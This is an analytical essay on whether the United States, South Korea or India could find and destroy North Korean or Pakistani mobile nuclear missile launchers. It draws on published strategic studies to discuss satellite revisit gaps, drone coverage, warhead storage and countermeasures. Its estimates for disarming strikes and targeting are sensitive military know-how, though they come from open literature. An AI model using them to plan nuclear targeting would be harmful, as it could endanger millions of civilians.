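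Lieber and Press calculate how many of 100 moderately hard shelters would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each. One hundred is a plausible number of targets for a disarming strike on North Korea, counting weapon stores and command posts. In 1985, land-based warheads would have left eight shelters standing. Modern submarine-launched warheads would leave none on average, if the attacker can quickly assign spare missiles to replace any that fail during launch. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where every shelter is and that the launchers are inside.

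Better accuracy also allows smaller bombs, which can explode high enough to avoid most radioactive fallout. The article compares two ways of attacking five hypothetical hardened sites near North Korea's edges. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding higher up would kill about as many people as a conventional attack, if the sites are outside cities. Either attack would have a better than 95% chance of destroying each site, but at exactly 95%, the chance of destroying all five would be only 77%. The low-fallout option uses four bombs per site, so attacking 100 sites would take 400 bombs, and aircraft would have to drop them all.

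### Watching the roads

In the second half of their argument, Lieber and Press say that sensors are now more varied, detect more kinds of signal, observe for longer, capture finer detail and deliver data faster. To measure the effect, they mapped North Korea's roads and terrain and worked out which stretches of road different sensors could cover.

A satellite passing within 1,500 km to either side of the peninsula can see about 90% of the roads on average, and a typical radar satellite makes such a pass about 2.5 times a day. On each pass it could scan up to 12 squares, each 150 km across. A square centred on a missile base covers every road within two hours' drive.

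| Sensors | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | 20 military and intelligence satellites; the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel share their data | Gaps as short as 24 minutes between passes |
| Stand-off drones | Four Global Hawks circling 80 km outside the country, 18 km up, with radars that reach 240 km | 54% of roads in continuous view |
| Penetrating drones | Four stealthy drones circling inside the country; another sensor alerts them; five minutes' flight at 800 km/h; sensors that reach 50 km | 84% of roads within reach |
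| Both kinds of drone | As above | 97% of roads |

The 24-minute average gap depends on allied satellites. Only six of the 20 satellites were American, and at 2.5 passes a day each, those six alone would leave an average gap of 96 minutes. Passes also bunch together. If they came at random times, about one gap in 12 would last more than an hour even with a 24-minute average.

The NRO has launched more than 200 satellites since 2023. If 40 of them carried suitable radars and each made 2.5 passes a day, they would add 100 daily passes to the 50 or so from the original 20 satellites, and the average gap between passes would fall below ten minutes. The number 40 is only an illustration because the real number is secret. Small satellites also scan less ground per pass.

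### From a visible road to a destroyed launcher

The 97% figure is the share of roads the drones would cover, not the share of launchers an attacker would find. The stand-off drones would see 54% of the roads, the penetrating drones would reach 84%, and together they would cover 97%, so 43% of the roads are within reach of the penetrating drones alone. On those roads, a drone could arrive within five minutes, but only if a passing satellite, a hidden ground sensor or some other source had already detected a vehicle. North Korea would presumably send its most valuable launchers there. Lieber and Press expect this too, and argue that it helps the searchers by concentrating the launchers in the north-central part of the country.

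A launcher doing 40 km/h can travel 16 km in a 24-minute gap between passes. A crew that knew the timetable could drive for 15 minutes after each pass, cover 10 km and shelter before the next. If it found a tunnel or a thick wood every 10 km, it would be 60 km from its base in two and a quarter hours. The article acknowledges this tactic but argues that the short gaps leave little room for error.

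A radar satellite can tell that something moving on a road is the size of a truck, but someone still has to identify the vehicle. Suppose the radars pick up 200 such vehicles in an hour, and each penetrating drone takes ten minutes to fly to one and examine it. Four drones could check 24 of them in that hour. North Korea's light traffic helps the attacker, since a large truck stands out more than it would in China, and analysts who had watched the bases for years could pick out the vehicles most likely to be launchers for the drones to check first.

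To destroy a launcher, the attacker has to see it, identify it, keep track of it and hit it. If the chance of success is 97% for the first step and 90% for each of the others, the attacker has about a 71% chance of destroying the launcher. Against ten ICBM launchers, it would have about a 3% chance of destroying them all, and about three would survive on average.

The bigger weakness is that the model covers only moving launchers. A launcher that reached its hiding place before the search began may not need to drive again until its crew receives an order to fire. Watching every road would not reveal a launcher parked inside a railway tunnel.

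### Objections and replies

Carr and MacDonald, two MIT researchers, raised a broader objection in a 2018 letter to *Physics and Society*, a newsletter of the American Physical Society. They accepted that silos had become vulnerable but said that few countries rely on them. They also objected that Lieber and Press had listed sensor trends that favour the searching side without comparing them with what the hiding side could do. MacDonald later made that comparison for radar satellites in the doctoral thesis that found cheap countermeasures would defeat them.

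In their reply, Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but said that rich countries would find them easier than poor ones. A few decades ago, a launcher crew deep inside its own country had little to fear. Now it has to time its moves around satellites, look for ground sensors and guard against other threats at the same time. Lieber and Press added that mobile missiles spend much of their time in hardened shelters, so the accuracy of an attacker's weapons matters against them too. Because North Korea is poor, their argument about wealth is persuasive for expensive countermeasures, such as modern air defences and anti-satellite weapons. It is weaker for tunnels and camouflage, which are inexpensive, and North Korea has been digging for decades.

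Submarines took up much of the rest of the debate. The physicist Saperstein wrote that nothing in the article threatened American missile submarines. Lieber and Press answered by pointing to the American record against Soviet submarines, and added that new submarines will have to evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) argued in *New Era or New Error?* that any serious estimate must start from the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear an American submarine, which depends on how much noise it makes, and that the article never attempted such an estimate. This is a strong objection to a claim about all nuclear arsenals, but it doesn't help North Korea, which has no quiet submarines.

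Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought the road analysis could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable launchers are, and noted a footnote warning against applying it to Russia or China. Green and Long (2017) argue that hunting China's mobile ICBMs is also far more feasible than sceptics suppose, but that is a separate argument about a much larger country. Lieber and Press are more careful than some who cite them, and write in their Belfer Center brief that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

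### What is public and what is secret

The roads, mountains and satellite orbits in the model come from open data. The radar performance is partly extrapolated from a published test in which a Canadian civilian satellite tracked ships at sea with a 150-km-wide scan. One of the researchers told Lieber and Press that the method should also work for trucks on land. The 50-km range for a stealth drone's sensors is an assumption, because the real figure is secret. One American drone radar has a published range of 25 km against a launcher moving at 11 km/h, and a longer range against a faster one. A shorter range would not invalidate the result, because at 35 km one more minute of flight would make up the difference.

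Some of the inputs are out of date. The 54% figure depends on the Global Hawk, which the US Air Force has been retiring. The 80-km distance kept the drones out of range of most North Korean air defences in 2017, but South Korea's national security adviser said in November 2024 that Russia had supplied North Korea with air-defence equipment.

The model leaves out the most important secrets. No public source shows which tunnels American intelligence has matched to which missiles, whether it can read the missile units' messages, or whether anyone has planted sensors beside their roads. Good information of this kind could make an attacker's real odds much better than any estimate based on road maps. North Korea has secrets too, such as spare tunnels, decoys and hide sites it has never used. Even the launcher counts depend heavily on parades, where the government chooses what to show.

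### South Korea's satellites and Kill Chain

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it plans to destroy North Korea's before they can be fired. Bowers and Hiim's *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021) describes three connected programmes. Under Kill Chain, South Korea would detect preparations for a launch and strike first with conventional missiles and aircraft. Missile defences would try to intercept any missiles the North still managed to launch. Under the third programme, South Korea threatens to retaliate against North Korea's leaders and military headquarters. South Korea announced the first two in 2012 and the third in 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test.

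President Moon Jae-in dropped the names Kill Chain and "massive punishment" in 2018 while negotiating with North Korea, but spending rose. South Korea planned to spend $27.9 billion on these capabilities in 2020–24, compared with $7.1 billion in its plan for 2016–20. The next government restored the names, and a new Strategic Command took charge of the forces in October 2024. Bowers and Hiim see the effort partly as insurance in case the United States abandons South Korea. They doubt that conventional weapons alone can credibly threaten North Korea's whole arsenal, and they expect North Korea to keep adapting to them.

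For years South Korea depended on American satellites to watch North Korea. Between December 2023 and November 2025 it launched five of its own under the 425 Project, one with optical and infrared cameras and four with radar. The military says that together they can observe a target about every two hours. That is 12 observations a day, or 2.4 per satellite, almost exactly the rate Lieber and Press calculated for a typical radar satellite. At night or under cloud, when the optical camera can't be used, the four radar satellites can observe a target about every two and a half hours.

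Officials originally said Kill Chain would take 30 minutes to destroy a launcher after detecting it. Satellites that return every two hours can't support that by themselves. A launcher could travel 80 km between passes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 20,000 square km, a sixth of the country. A crew with a solid-fuelled missile could also leave its tunnel, fire and return without any of the five satellites passing over. The satellites are much more useful for identifying bases and routines, and for detecting when a whole unit has left its garrison. Aircraft would have to follow individual launchers. South Korea has four Global Hawks, but keeping one drone constantly on station takes about three, so the fleet can sustain only one of the four orbits the model assumed.

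South Korea is adding more satellites. The military's Agency for Defense Development has built a solid-fuelled rocket to put small radar satellites over North Korea at short notice, and in June 2026 it was preparing to fly the full four-stage version for the first time, according to Space Daily's *South Korea's military built a solid-fuel rocket* (2026). In October, five South Korean microsatellites sent back pictures within a day of launch, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korean microsatellite constellation captures first images within a day of launch* (2026). The space agency plans to launch military reconnaissance satellites on the country's own Nuri rocket, but not until 2031, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch military satellites aboard homegrown Nuri rocket in 2031* (2026). If South Korea eventually cuts the interval to 30 minutes, the circle shrinks to about 1,260 square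 km, which is manageable for an aircraft already nearby but still large for a missile.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

An attacker has the best chance of destroying the launchers while they are in their tunnels, because it then has to find bases, which don't move, and it can spend years looking for them. But the chance of missing at least one base rises quickly with the number of bases. If American intelligence has a 95% chance of correctly identifying each of 20 bases, it has a 36% chance of identifying them all. If only four of those bases hold ICBMs, it has an 81% chance of identifying all four.

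Destroying the missiles inside an underground base is harder than finding its entrance. The United States dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on two underground nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, according to the blog post *Bunker Busting North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2025). Blocking a missile base's entrances would take less force, but Iran reopened blocked tunnels within weeks or months. To keep them blocked, the attacker would have to watch every tunnel at once and keep aircraft overhead to bomb anyone who started digging. Nuclear weapons would be more thorough, but the attacker would be using them near the Chinese border and in peacetime.

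Surprise would also be hard to achieve. A conventional attack on this scale needs hundreds of aircraft, and moving them to the region might prompt North Korea to send its launchers out. Missiles fired from submarines would give much less warning. But South Korea and Japan would be exposed to attack from any surviving launcher, and both would want a say in whether to strike.

Governments have considered disarming strikes before. Ludvik notes that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one ended in such a strike, partly because of conventional deterrence, alliances and geography. Kelly (2026), in *A North Korean SSBN is an Advertent Escalation Risk*, thinks the most likely trigger for a deliberate allied attack would be a North Korean submarine armed with nuclear missiles, because it would make the country harder for the allies to disarm in a crisis.

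### A crisis with the launchers dispersed

Once the launchers have left their bases, the attacker's knowledge of those bases loses most of its value, and the attacker still can't use all its sensors. Allied drones could fly over the sea and south of the border, but sending them over North Korea could start the war the allies were trying to avoid. Without those flights, 54% of the roads in the model are under continuous watch, and only satellites cover the rest.

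The stand-off drones are useful mostly near the coasts and the border. CSIS puts the Sino-ri missile base 212 km north of the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, so a drone flying 80 km south of the zone would be almost 300 km away, beyond the assumed range of its radar. A drone over the Yellow Sea could get close enough, if no hill blocked its radar. Bases deep in the northern mountains are better protected.

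The attacker's best opportunity is during dispersal, when heavy trucks leave known valleys by known roads. With satellites passing every 24 minutes, an hour's drive would expose a careless crew to two or three of them. If this tracking worked, the attacker might know roughly where many of the launchers had gone. But a satellite has to make another pass in its sharper imaging mode to check whether a truck-sized object is a launcher, and by then the object may be indoors. Crews still have to meet the units that carry their warheads, which gives the attacker another chance to find them.

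This is the worst of the three situations for a disarming strike. The launchers are hidden, and the attacker can't fly over them or check its intelligence by bombing suspicious trucks. If North Korea kept a few launchers in the field permanently, an attacker would face the same difficulty in peacetime, which is why the dispersal that the Institute for the Study of War reported in August 2026 matters.

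### A war already under way

War removes many of these restrictions. Allied forces could attack air defences, fly aircraft over the interior and send drones on riskier missions. The attacker could also accept more mistakes. Lieber and Press suggest that if North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, a large vehicle on a road near a missile base might be enough to justify a strike, without closer identification. Firing a conventional weapon would require less evidence than firing a nuclear one.

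But South Korea would want the sensors over the artillery that threatens Seoul and the short-range launchers firing at its airfields, while the ICBM launchers could stay hidden and silent. Keeping four penetrating drones in position takes at least 12 aircraft, even with no losses. In Iran in 2026, bombing put perhaps half of the launchers out of action in 40 days. If the hunt in North Korea went as well, about five of ten ICBM launchers would still be available after the same period.

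That could help the United States a great deal, because it has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to stop a small number of ICBMs and could fire eight at each of the five remaining missiles. South Korea could not count on the same relief, because 100 of the 200 shorter-range launchers would remain. At one nuclear warhead for every five launchers, about 20 of those would be nuclear.

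## Could Pakistan's missiles be found and destroyed?

Pakistan is much harder to search than North Korea. It covers about 800,000 square km, nearly seven times as much, and it has crowded roads and an air force that can shoot down intruders. India has the strongest reason to look for Pakistan's missiles, though it has far fewer sensors than the United States. But three of the six garrisons that outside analysts have linked to Pakistan's nuclear missiles lie within 150 km of the Indian border, and Indian intelligence has studied the force for decades.

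### Garrisons, airfields and submarines

Kristensen and colleagues identified the six garrisons from commercial satellite images and think there may be eight or nine in all. The garrisons with short-range missiles are mostly near India, and those with medium-range missiles are further inland.

| Garrison | Location | Launchers seen or suspected | Weapon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujranwala | 60 km from India | Nasr | Reinforced bunker with a covered passage to a loading hall |
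| Pano Aqil | 85 km from India | Babur, Shaheen-I | Partly buried store with a covered ramp to a loading hall |
| Akro | 145 km from India | Babur | Underground complex beneath the garages |
| Sargodha | Kirana Hills, in the north-east | Babur, Shaheen-II, perhaps only for training | At least ten entrances in a hillside |
| Dera Ghazi Khan | Central Pakistan | Shaheen-II | None identified |
| Khuzdar | Furthest of the six from India | Ghauri or Shaheen-II | Possible underground store |

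The garages at Pano Aqil have room for about 50 vehicles and those at Akro for 12, though support trucks probably take some of the spaces. Launchers often stand in the open at the plant near Islamabad that assembles them, and Pakistan has shown most of its nuclear-capable missiles on parade. An Indian agency could therefore train recognition software on real examples. It is much harder to tell which launchers have a nuclear role, because every type can also carry a conventional warhead.

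Some of Pakistan's launchers threaten India more than others. The Nasr flies only 60 to 70 km and is meant for use against invading troops. The Ghaznavi, with a range of 290 km, can't reach Delhi. The Ghauri and Shaheen-II can fly well over 1,000 km, and American intelligence estimated in 2020 that Pakistan had fewer than 50 launchers for each. An Indian government that wanted to protect its cities would target these two first, along with the Shaheen-I and the Babur cruise missile. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Clary and Narang put Pakistan's longer-range nuclear force at perhaps several dozen weapons.

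Aircraft add many more places to attack. Pakistan's five squadrons of Mirage fighters, its most likely nuclear bombers, fly from two bases, but the air force has practised scattering its planes for decades. Clary and Narang calculated how many nuclear warheads India would need to cover the possible airfields. They counted two for each of the 11 main bases, one for each of 24 other airfields with runways longer than 7,500 feet, and one for each of 43 more with shorter runways that the Mirage V might be able to use. The total is 89 warheads, at a time when India had 130 to 140. This excludes motorways, from which Pakistani pilots also practise flying.

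Even a direct hit on an airfield might leave some aircraft intact. A 1954 American study found that spreading bombers around the edge of a base reduced the share lost to a 40-kiloton explosion from 80% to 22%. India could use a bigger bomb, but Clary and Narang estimate that one large enough to destroy aircraft around the edge of the Sargodha air base would kill nearly 400,000 people.

Pakistan's sea-based force barely exists so far. Pakistan has tested its submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, only twice, in 2017 and 2018. The missile has a stated range of 450 km, so a submarine would have to leave Pakistani waters to reach any large Indian city. Pakistan has three submarines that could probably carry it and has ordered eight more from China. Until several can stay at sea, India could destroy much of this force in port.

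### Roads and traffic

Pakistan has roughly 260,000 km of roads, about ten times as many as North Korea. That is 0.33 km per square km of land, twice the density Li used for China. If a satellite saw a launcher 15 minutes ago and the launcher can drive at 40 km/h, an attacker has to consider about 104 km of road, compared with 53 km at the Chinese density.

India's smaller warheads make the problem worse. The radius of a given level of blast grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 20-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within about 1.7 km, compared with Li's figure of almost 2.9 km for 100 kilotons. Each one would cover about 3.4 km of road, and India would need about 30 to be sure of hitting that one launcher. In the crowded plains of Punjab, such an attack would kill enormous numbers of people.

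Trucks carry most of Pakistan's freight. If a drone's radar tracked 10,000 heavy vehicles there in a day and software mistook one in 500 for a missile launcher, the software would raise 20 false alarms. The attacker would have to check every alarm while the trucks kept moving. Among 200 vehicles on North Korea's emptier roads, the same software would usually raise no false alarms. Bridges and weight limits restrict Pakistan's heaviest launchers, but a Shaheen-I on a four-axle truck can use many ordinary roads.

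### Where the warheads are

Pakistan is widely thought to store its warheads separately from its missiles. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of the complex that builds the missiles, said in 2013 that even the warheads are kept in parts, in three or four different places, and that crews assemble them "only at the eleventh hour", according to Kristensen and colleagues.

If that is accurate, an attacker in peacetime could concentrate on the stores, because a launcher without a warhead can't carry out a nuclear attack. Separating the parts might even make this easier. Suppose a group of warheads depends on parts in four stores, and India has a 70% chance of finding and destroying each store. The chance that it destroys at least one, and so disables the warheads, is 1 − 0.3^4, or about 99%. If Pakistan kept the same warheads complete in a single store, the chance would be 70%. Spare parts elsewhere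 would remove most of this advantage.

Once a crisis begins, Pakistan would presumably start assembling warheads, and searchers could then also look for the convoys carrying the parts. But after the warheads had reached the launchers, an attack on the storage sites would hit empty buildings, and an attacker could easily misjudge when that had happened. Covered ramps at several garrisons would hide this last step from satellites.

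The evidence for separate storage is weak. Mubarakmand made his statement 13 years ago, and no outsider can check it. The layout of the garrisons suggests that some warheads may be close to their launchers, since crews could load them quickly from a bunker joined to a loading hall. In 2024 Khalid Kidwai, who used to run the organisation that manages the arsenal, described Pakistan's nuclear capability as "operationally ready". These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because "different places" could mean separate buildings on one base. An attacker would need to know whether it meant separate buildings or separate bases, and satellite pictures of the roofs would not be enough to tell.

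### India's satellites

In 2003 India's best imaging satellites showed details no smaller than about 6 metres, too coarse to pick out a truck. By 2018 India had at least six satellites that could show details of a metre or less, and it could buy sharper pictures from foreign companies. A retired Indian imagery analyst wrote in 2017 that "nothing can be hidden from satellite imagery". Clary and Narang quote this claim as a sign of what some officials may believe.

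India plans a much larger fleet of surveillance satellites. The third phase of its Space-Based Surveillance programme would put 52 satellites into orbit at a cost of 269.68 billion rupees, or about $3.2 billion. The Indian Space Research Organisation is to build 21 of them, and three private companies the other 31. Outlook Business' *India to Fast-Track Military Satellite Launch Under ₹26,968-Crore Mission* reports that the first launch is expected in April 2026 and the last at the end of 2029. An official quoted in The Mirror Asia's *India fast-tracks border surveillance satellites* (2025) said the new satellites would add radar images taken day and night and in all weather.

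ISRO missed the April date because it launched nothing between 12 January and 4 September 2026. *ISRO’s comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05* (Lele, 2026) attributes the gap to two failures of the agency's most trusted rocket. The first destroyed the radar satellite EOS-09 in May 2025, and the second destroyed EOS-N1, a satellite built by the military's research agency, in January 2026. Lele lists two working radar satellites in the same series as EOS-09. India has launched other radar satellites outside that series, but the losses have delayed the expansion it wanted.

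If two radar satellites each passed over a place 2.5 times a day, the rate Lieber and Press calculated for Korea, the average gap between passes would be nearly five hours, long enough for a launcher to drive 190 km. If half of India's planned 52 satellites carried radar, the gap would fall to about 22 minutes, close to the 24 minutes in Lieber and Press's North Korean model, and the distance would fall to 15 km. India hasn't published how many will carry radar, so this is only an indication of what the full constellation might do.

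EOS-05, the satellite that ISRO finally launched in September, won't help India much in finding launchers. ISRO's chairman said it would allow continuous monitoring of India and nearby regions (Hindustan Times, *Why ‘Naughty Boy’ satellite launch, ISRO's 1st success this year*, 2026). But its sharpest sensor has a resolution of about 42 metres from its very high orbit, so an 18-metre launcher would fill less than 3% of one pixel. The satellite can continuously monitor floods and forests, but it can't track vehicles that small.

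India's shortage of launches predates the two failures. jatan.space's *Indian Space issue 33* describes fewer than ten launches a year, rockets too weak for the country's heaviest satellites, and a navigation system left incomplete by the same problems. Private companies may help. Skyroot's Vikram-1 reached orbit on its first attempt in July 2026 (Jewett, *Skyroot Aerospace Makes History for India With First Launch Success*, 2026). But GalaxEye, which combines optical and radar sensors on one satellite, had a fault on its first spacecraft and plans two more within 24 months (IANS, *GalaxEye plans two new OptoSAR satellites after Mission Drishti*, 2026). The prime minister has asked for at least 300 satellites in orbit within five or six years (Jacob, *India Plans 300 Satellites, Space Station By 2035*, 2026). That looks very ambitious after a year in which ISRO had attempted two launches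 by early September.

Until then, India has to supplement its own satellites with foreign ones. A senior general said in 2024 that the military could not keep depending on them (Arthur 2024, *India plans to spend $3 billion on space*). A foreign company or government might stop supplying images during a nuclear crisis, when India would need them most.

### Drones and air defences

Drones could fill some of the gaps. Clary and Narang describe how an Israeli-made Heron, with a range of up to 1,000 km, might circle near a suspected weapons store. Its moving-target radar would detect any vehicle that left and could then image it in detail on the road. One drone could in principle follow every launcher leaving a single base, but if several went in different directions, it would soon be unable to follow them all.

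India's Heron drone isn't stealthy, and Pakistan has fighters and Chinese-made missiles that can shoot it down. India has ordered 31 larger American MQ-9B drones, with deliveries due from 2029, but Houthi forces in Yemen have shot down several similar MQ-9 Reapers. India would need a successful air campaign before it could keep such drones over Pakistan for hours. In May 2025 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, acknowledged that India had lost fighters in that month's conflict with Pakistan.

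An Indian airborne radar with a range of 240 km, flying 80 km inside India, would reach at most 160 km into Pakistan. That area includes Gujranwala, Pano Aqil and Akro. Much of it is flat, so few hills would block the radar. But a launcher leaving Akro would need to drive only about 15 km west to get out of range, which takes under half an hour at 40 km/h. The garrisons further inland, where Pakistan seems to keep its medium-range missiles, would already be out of range.

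### Does India want to disarm Pakistan?

Officially, India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear, chemical or biological attack. It threatens massive retaliation even if Pakistan uses a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops. Clary and Narang argue that many Indians no longer believe this threat, because carrying it out would mean killing millions of Pakistani civilians in response to an attack on soldiers. Smaller retaliation would leave Pakistan able to hit Indian cities with its long-range missiles. A disarming strike seems to offer a third choice, and if it worked, India could also punish Pakistan for terrorist attacks without fearing nuclear war.

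Their first evidence is what officials have said. In a 2016 book, Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, described a "potential gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that a nuclear launch was imminent. He also wrote that Pakistani use of battlefield nuclear weapons would free India to launch a "comprehensive first strike". The same year, the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked of India's no-first-use policy, "why should I bind myself?", though he said he was speaking personally.

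Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that a policy of striking first would need surveillance that lets a country detect, identify, track and destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons in real time and in all weather, including weapons underground or in the field. India isn't close to meeting that standard.

Clary and Narang's second kind of evidence is what India has bought and built. Between 2003 and 2018, India added more accurate missiles, better satellites, longer-range drones and missile defences. Retaliating against cities doesn't require great accuracy. Some of the missiles are clearly meant for China, but others, such as the 300-km BrahMos cruise missile, have ranges that suit Pakistan. India has also tested the longer-range Agni-III on a high path that brought it down after only 1,500 km. India also seems to keep part of its force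 ready to fire within minutes, with some warheads already sealed in canisters with their missiles, so Pakistan might see no preparations before an attack.

Reactions began before the article appeared, because Narang had made a similar argument at a Washington conference in March 2017. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, noted that the analysts Ajai Shukla, Shashank Joshi and Ankit Panda supported his argument. A more sceptical reply from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said that India has always had nuclear hawks, but that most are retired officers with no power to set policy. It added that governments usually tolerate them without following their advice.

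Clary and Narang answer that Menon and Nagal held the most relevant jobs in the system, and that the government has had several chances to reject their interpretation and hasn't. But the government may have stayed silent to keep Pakistan guessing. Narang's views have also changed. When Menon described the policy loosely in a 2010 speech, Narang called the fuss "much ado about nothing".

The purchases could have other explanations. Nearly all surveillance equipment has ordinary military uses, and weapons scientists tend to make missiles more accurate whether or not a strategy calls for it. Clary and Narang consider this but think it unlikely that a poor country would keep paying for such costly systems without a purpose. They also consider whether the hints are a bluff meant to make Pakistan waste money, but think the danger to India would outweigh the benefit. Their evidence makes it very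 plausible that influential Indians want a disarming option, but it gives weaker support to the claim that any government has adopted a plan for one. In August 2019 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that India still followed its no-first-use policy but that the future would depend on circumstances. Both sides of the debate could cite his statement.

### Would India's weapons be enough?

Clary and Narang themselves doubt that a disarming strike would work. India could hit most targets whose location it knows, but a mobile launcher can move while a missile is in flight. The BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers 300 km in about five minutes, which is short compared with most missile flights. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 km/h can still travel 3.5 km, and a conventional warhead has to land within tens of metres of it. For this reason, and because so many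 conventional weapons would be needed, Clary and Narang expect that India would have to use nuclear weapons to disarm Pakistan.

India might have to use a large share of these warheads on Pakistan's underground stores. Some stores seem big enough for dozens of launchers, but an attacker can't tell from outside whether they are full or empty. Without a plan of the tunnels, it might need a separate warhead for each entrance. Satellite images show at least ten entrances at Sargodha, so that site alone could require at least ten warheads. But if many launchers were still inside the stores, blocking the entrances might be India's most effective attack.

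India might hope to intercept any missiles that survived a first strike. Clary and Narang imagine a strike that destroys 90% of Pakistan's longer-range weapons and leaves about five missiles. If Indian defences had an 80% chance of stopping each one, they would stop all five only about a third of the time. India's defence research agency once claimed a success rate of 99.8% for its own system, which Clary and Narang say "strains mathematical credulity". India has also bought the Russian S-400, which can intercept some missiles. But Pakistan is developing the Ababeel missile to carry several warheads, so stopping each Ababeel that survived might take several successful interceptions.

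Clary and Narang compare India's position with that of the United States during the Scud hunt of 1991. They think India can probably watch an area more persistently than the United States could then, though not enormously so. India has also had decades to map likely hiding places, which the Americans had not done in Iraq. These advantages are real, but Iraq's launchers survived even though the United States had complete control of the sky, and India could not expect such control over Pakistan.

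### Four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought a short conflict in May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. India fired conventional missiles at Pakistani military bases. Pakistan later advertised repair contracts, which show some of what was hit. Kristensen and colleagues list the air bases Shahbaz, Nur Khan and Masroor (one of the two Mirage bases), and facilities at Sargodha, where the runway needed work. India's conventional missiles can therefore get through Pakistan's defences and hit bases connected with its nuclear forces.

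All of these are fixed sites with known coordinates. Repair contracts would not reveal the loss of a truck, so they can't show whether India hit any mobile launchers. There is also no sign that India was trying to find the nuclear-armed launchers, which both governments had strong reasons to leave alone. The fighting was a good test of India's missiles, but it provides little evidence about India's ability to track a hidden force.

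Local videos suggested an explosion close to the arsenal, in the Kirana Hills next to the underground complex at Sargodha. An Indian air marshal denied attacking the place and said that the air force was "neither aware of what is there nor did it target it". The Nuclear Notebook publicly describes the complex, so he was much more likely trying to calm things down than admitting that the air force didn't know what was there.

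### What the United States would be looking for

Pakistan's missiles can't reach the United States. In December 2024 Jon Finer, then the deputy national security adviser, warned that they might eventually, and officials told outside experts that a missile with that range was "several years to a decade" away. So far, American planners have mainly worried that Pakistan might lose control of a weapon.

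Public evidence of American plans is limited. Reporting from 2011, which Kristensen and colleagues cite, described Pentagon contingency plans to take the weapons away if Pakistan's government could no longer control them. Pakistani officials have repeatedly rejected claims that their weapons are insecure. American worries seem to have eased. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2018 that Pakistan was improving its nuclear security, and didn't mention the subject in its 2025 assessment of the country's forces.

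Securing a weapon is a different operation from destroying an arsenal. A team sent to secure a weapon has to find the warhead or its nuclear material, reach it on the ground, and disable it or carry it away. Bombing a tunnel shut might not be enough, since it might only delay whoever was inside. The team may be looking for one stolen weapon, or for the weapons at one base that rebels have seized, and loyal Pakistani troops might help. A disarming strike would have to disable the whole force at once, before any launcher fired, and the Pakistani army would resist.

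Separate storage also affects the two operations differently. A group that stole only some of the parts would have no working weapon, so searchers might have days or weeks to find them. But the searchers would have to find every store of dangerous material to remove it all. Thieves would not follow the army's routines, so years of watching garrisons might be little help in finding them. An attempt to secure the weapons over the government's objections would look to Pakistan like the start of a disarming strike.

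If the United States did search for launchers, its satellites would be far better than India's, but its drones would be worse placed. American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so without the use of Indian territory, the drones would have to fly mainly over the Arabian Sea. From 80 km offshore, the same 240-km radar would cover only a strip of southern Pakistan, leaving the launchers in Punjab hundreds of kilometres out of range.

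### What AI could change

| | North Korea | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 120,000 square km | About 800,000 square km |
| Roads | About 25,000 km, with light traffic | About 260,000 km, with heavy traffic |
| Warheads | About 60 | About 170 |
| Most likely searcher | The United States and South Korea | India |
| Average gap between radar satellites | 24 minutes in Lieber and Press's model | Nearly five hours with two satellites; 22 minutes if half of the planned 52 carry radar |
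| Air defences | Weak, with some recent Russian help | Modern fighters and Chinese-made missiles |

North Korea is an easier target than Pakistan by nearly every measure in the table, though its arsenal is growing faster. It added ten warheads in 2025, while Pakistan added none, according to EurAsian Times (2026). Pakistan's main disadvantage is that many of its bases are close enough to India for aircraft to watch them without crossing the border.

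Software could help India most in watching those bases. Change detection could alert analysts when guard vehicles gathered at a garrison or a row of garages emptied. Such monitoring doesn't need continuous coverage, and commercial satellites already supply many of the images. India's defence ministry displayed 75 military AI products in 2022, including some for surveillance, but that doesn't show that any of them can do this reliably.

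AI could also help pick launchers out of traffic, but only if a radar or camera is close enough to see the trucks. India has few sensors that could stay over Pakistan's interior. Better software can reduce 20 false alarms to two, but it can't produce a current image of a road that no satellite has passed over for five hours. AI could schedule the existing satellites better, which might save a few minutes.

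Warheads are harder to locate than launchers. A Shaheen-II launcher looks the same in a picture whether its missile carries a nuclear warhead, a conventional one or none. Language models might find clues in intercepted messages or in the way guards escort a convoy, but without a source inside Pakistan's nuclear program, nobody could check the models' conclusions before the attack.

For the next few years, India's ability to find Pakistan's missiles will probably depend more on its rockets than on its algorithms. American help could change this sooner. The two countries agreed in 2020 to share geospatial data, and live American radar tracks would improve India's chances far more than running a better detector on Indian images. But the United States would then be helping one nuclear power target another, which it has so far had strong reasons to avoid.

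## Can the hiding side keep ahead?

A state can save a mobile launcher by disrupting any one step of the search for it, so it doesn't have to defeat every sensor. Most of the methods for doing this are older than machine analysis, and several are cheap. Analysts disagree about whether AI will make these methods more useful or less useful.

### Where each countermeasure works

| Countermeasure | Step it disrupts | How it works | The attacker's likely answer |
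|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Detection | Rock blocks cameras and radar | Watch or block the entrances |
| Netting, roofs and trees | Detection | They hide the vehicle's shape or weaken its radar echo | Look from other angles and with other sensors |
| Decoys | Identification | They add false targets | Check each target with a different kind of sensor |
| Irregular movement | Prediction and track custody | Past habits become a poor guide | Look more often |
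| Radio silence | Location by signals intelligence | Receivers have nothing to locate | Wait for a lapse, or tap landlines |
| Jamming | Detection and weapon guidance | Noise drowns the radar echo or the weapon's signals | Locate the jammer, or change frequency |
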